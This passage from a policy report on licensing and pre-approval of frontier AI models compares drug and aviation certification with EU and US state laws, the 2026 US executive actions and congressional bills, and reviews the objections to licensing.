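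Requiring approval at release works reasonably well for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unapproved drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it. But a frontier model can do harm long before its developer sells it. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a company can use its strongest model to write code and help train the next one for months without offering it to customers. A slow review at release could make this worse by giving the company a reason to keep its best models in-house for longer.

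*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring approval before training and again before deployment, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOPs would apply for a Training Authorization. The application would describe the model and its data, give a timetable, and forecast the model's test scores at several points during training, each with a margin of error. It would also set out safety measures and show that the data centres are secure enough for a model of the predicted ability.

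During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise its predictions and may have to tighten security. The regulator can pause the run in extreme cases, such as when a model a third of the way through training already matches the best existing model. Developers have reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary security and one that is too low risks a pause.

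While training continues, the regulator draws up a Certification Basis, a list of specific requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. Doing this work during training saves time. The proposal bases its idea of a good requirement on aviation rules, such as the rule that emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Once the model has met every requirement, the regulator issues a certificate stating where and how the developer may deploy it.

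The certificate would cover internal deployment too, but this is hard to enforce because a company can start using a model in-house without outsiders noticing. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment as the first of five major challenges and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also compare the company's computing logs with its certificates.

Each gate has a weak point. The Training Authorization depends on forecasts, and AISI's forecasts of hacking ability fell well short in 2026. The second gate needs requirements that testers can check by experiment. They can check whether a model completes a particular cyberattack, but nobody can yet write a requirement for good motives that is as testable as a requirement for ten minutes of light. For misalignment, a regulator would have to either accept a safety case with acknowledged gaps or refuse approval.

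### Who judges, and what happens if nobody decides

The developer can judge its own evidence, hire an auditor to do so, or submit it to a government tester. Two American proposals would let private firms do much of this work under public supervision. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits by approved independent agencies. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, would hand testing to private firms only gradually, as a healthy market for it develops. It would require the government to approve those firms and keep the power to act if they failed; without that power, an auditor who found a dangerous model could only report it.

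The drafter also has to decide what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for approval instead. An AI law that only lets officials block a model works like the 1938 rule, so an understaffed agency will let through models that it would delay under a licensing law. A drafter who fears dangerous releases will prefer a licence, while one who fears delay will prefer a power to block, with a deadline for using it.

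### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself, covering its quality management system and the technical file on the product. AI in medical devices generally goes to a notified body, as PIP's breast implants did.

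The duties for general-purpose models are closer to what a frontier regulator would need. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and proposals up to June 2026, lists four duties for the most capable models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity.

| Law | Checks on the process | Checks on the model | Who can block a release |
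|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Quality management system | Technical file, usually assessed by the provider | A notified body, where the system needs its certificate |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Risk management, cybersecurity, incident reports | Evaluations by the developer or outsiders | Nobody in advance, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
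| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The developer's own risk assessment | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | The developer's own risk assessment | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Risk assessment, with a mandatory outside audit every year | Nobody |

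All three state laws rely mainly on process assurance. *Trust but Verify* explains that California's law was a response to a dilemma: rules written too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so it does not require prior approval of AI systems. Large developers must, however, regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

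California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement, while Illinois kept it. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. CSIS notes that the code calls for outside evaluation unless the developer can't find suitable experts or the model is similar to one already considered safe. The second exception works much like 510(k) clearance and has the same weakness.

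The laws also differ in which models they cover. The EU's stricter duties start at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two, though such estimates can lag behind the newest models. The revenue test would exclude a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would include it.

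The laws also cover different harms. The state laws focus on catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses the same figures in its draft federal legislation. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to one person.

A broad list of harms doesn't guarantee that regulators hear about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the reporting duty depends on an unclear definition. A drafter can avoid this problem by naming the events that must be reported, including any unauthorised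 access to an outside computer, even if no one can yet prove harm.

### From a voluntary review to licensing bills

The American debate changed quickly after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities on its own. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared a possible review of such models to the FDA's approval of drugs. CSIS quotes him saying models would be released "after they've been proven safe".

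The order President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump withdrew that draft in May, reportedly because he worried it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the maximum to 30 days. It lets developers volunteer a model for review before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

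The order sets up a check on the model, but the check covers only hacking ability and has no failing result. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Thirty days is enough for many hacking tests, but the largest trial of novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks. The order does not require a review before employees start using the model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The public lost access to both. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration had approved a wider launch by July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In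 early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary reviews but didn't publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its claim that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a reasonable one. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly objects that an administration with no explicit authority from Congress was deciding, largely in secret, which models could go on sale.

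In September, senators tried to create that authority. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block certain models, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The draft combined a duty covering developers' processes with a power to block products, and it would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz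 had ruled out a committee vote before the November election.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This wait would restrict one kind of internal use, which the June order does not do.

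According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals before it by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main gate or power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal use as well as release, with a power to block release |
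| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring tests before internal use. It would also let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a set level of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research. Its main weakness is that most measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow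 about 14-fold over those 18 months.

The White House is acting without a statute. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Conditions that made drug approval workable

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell asked what conditions approval needed to work in the drug industry and whether frontier AI meets them. Later events have changed some of the answers.

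| Condition | In drug regulation | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to approve | A molecule | Partly met: a hash identifies the weights, but tools and further training change what a model can do |
| Known companies | Sponsors register the drugs they test | Mostly met at the frontier, less so for companies that modify published weights |
| Tests that measure the risk | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Fairly good for hacking, weaker for biology, poor for misalignment |
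| Tests that outsiders can observe | Registered trials in hospitals | Poorly met, since most testing happens inside the company |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and pharmacies deal mainly in approved drugs | Partly met: large training runs need large data centres, but internal use is easy to hide |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, pharmacists and insurers | Still forming |

The unit of approval matters partly because regulators learn by pooling experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Reports about one version of a model are even easier to combine, since every copy is identical, but regulators may learn little from them about the next version. An approval law should therefore require developers to record which version and settings were in use when an incident happened.

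The hardest condition to meet is having tests that measure the risk. With a drug, a reviewer usually knows which harms to look for and can estimate how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two difficulties with AI. Sometimes experts can name a harm but can't estimate its probability, and sometimes nobody has thought of the harm at all. They point out that the stress tests American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Approval can do little about harms nobody has thought of.

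Even where good tests exist, someone has to make sure that companies run them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised (31%). Carpenter and Ezell also note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. A frontier regulator could manage with far fewer staff because it would oversee fewer companies, perhaps five to ten in the United States by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. But it would need people who can read training logs and challenge a developer's tests, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

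Carpenter and Ezell conclude that it would be a mistake to apply drug-style approval to frontier AI simplistically, but they don't rule it out. Some of the conditions that approval depends on didn't exist when drug regulation began, and regulation helped create them. For example, companies set up compliance departments because they had to report to the FDA, and those departments made the companies easier to supervise. A law that starts with registration, incident reports and access for testers could create similar conditions for AI before officials have to refuse approval to any system.

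### Objections to licensing

Critics, including the Cato Institute and the Center for Data Innovation, object to licensing on grounds of unclear standards, delay, political discretion and free speech.

The best-founded complaint is that approval lacks clear standards. If nobody can say what counts as passing, developers can't prepare and officials can refuse anything. The law can partly address this by limiting refusals to named hazards and requiring the regulator to publish a test and a threshold for each, even if some test details stay secret. That would work for hacking, but for misalignment, even a short-term, renewable approval based on a safety case would leave a good deal to judgement.

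Delay does more harm with some models than with others. Mythos could help defenders find flaws in their own software, so holding it back also slowed repairs. The June order partly addresses this by giving selected operators of critical infrastructure early access. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A developer that would have run the same tests anyway loses only the time the agency takes to decide, which a fixed deadline can limit. But a deadline shorter than the slowest necessary test would force the agency to decide without that test's result.

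Delay also favours companies that can afford to wait. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out rivals. A high spending threshold protects start-ups from the paperwork, but standards that the largest developers helped to write could still put them at a disadvantage.

The events of 2026 support the worry about political discretion. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election but denies it to the other party's, or that holds back a model because it competes with one the president's family has invested in. Yet officials restricted Mythos and delayed GPT-5.6 without any licensing law, so declining to pass one doesn't remove that discretion. A statute could require written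 reasons, a time limit on emergency orders and a quick appeal to a court. The center asks for public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

The speech objection is strongest when someone wants to publish a model's weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and struck down the rule requiring a licence to export it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The speech argument is harder to make for weights because people can't read them as they read source code. Officials could also use licensing to censor models by secretly making approval depend on what a model says about politics. The center thinks such demands are easy to imagine from an administration that has already issued an order against "woke AI".

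American courts have allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A law requiring approval of AI models would have a better chance of surviving a challenge if it had the same protections and covered only dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. But drug approval is strong largely because the company has to produce the evidence, and the law would lose that strength if a court made the government prove that a model is dangerous.

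Some opponents would rely on liability, letting people who are harmed sue the developer. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval and liability already coexist in many industries. Liability works best when a victim can identify the cause and the company can pay. A developer could compensate the customers of a hacked website, but no company could pay for an epidemic, and investigators might never trace the epidemic to the model that helped cause it.
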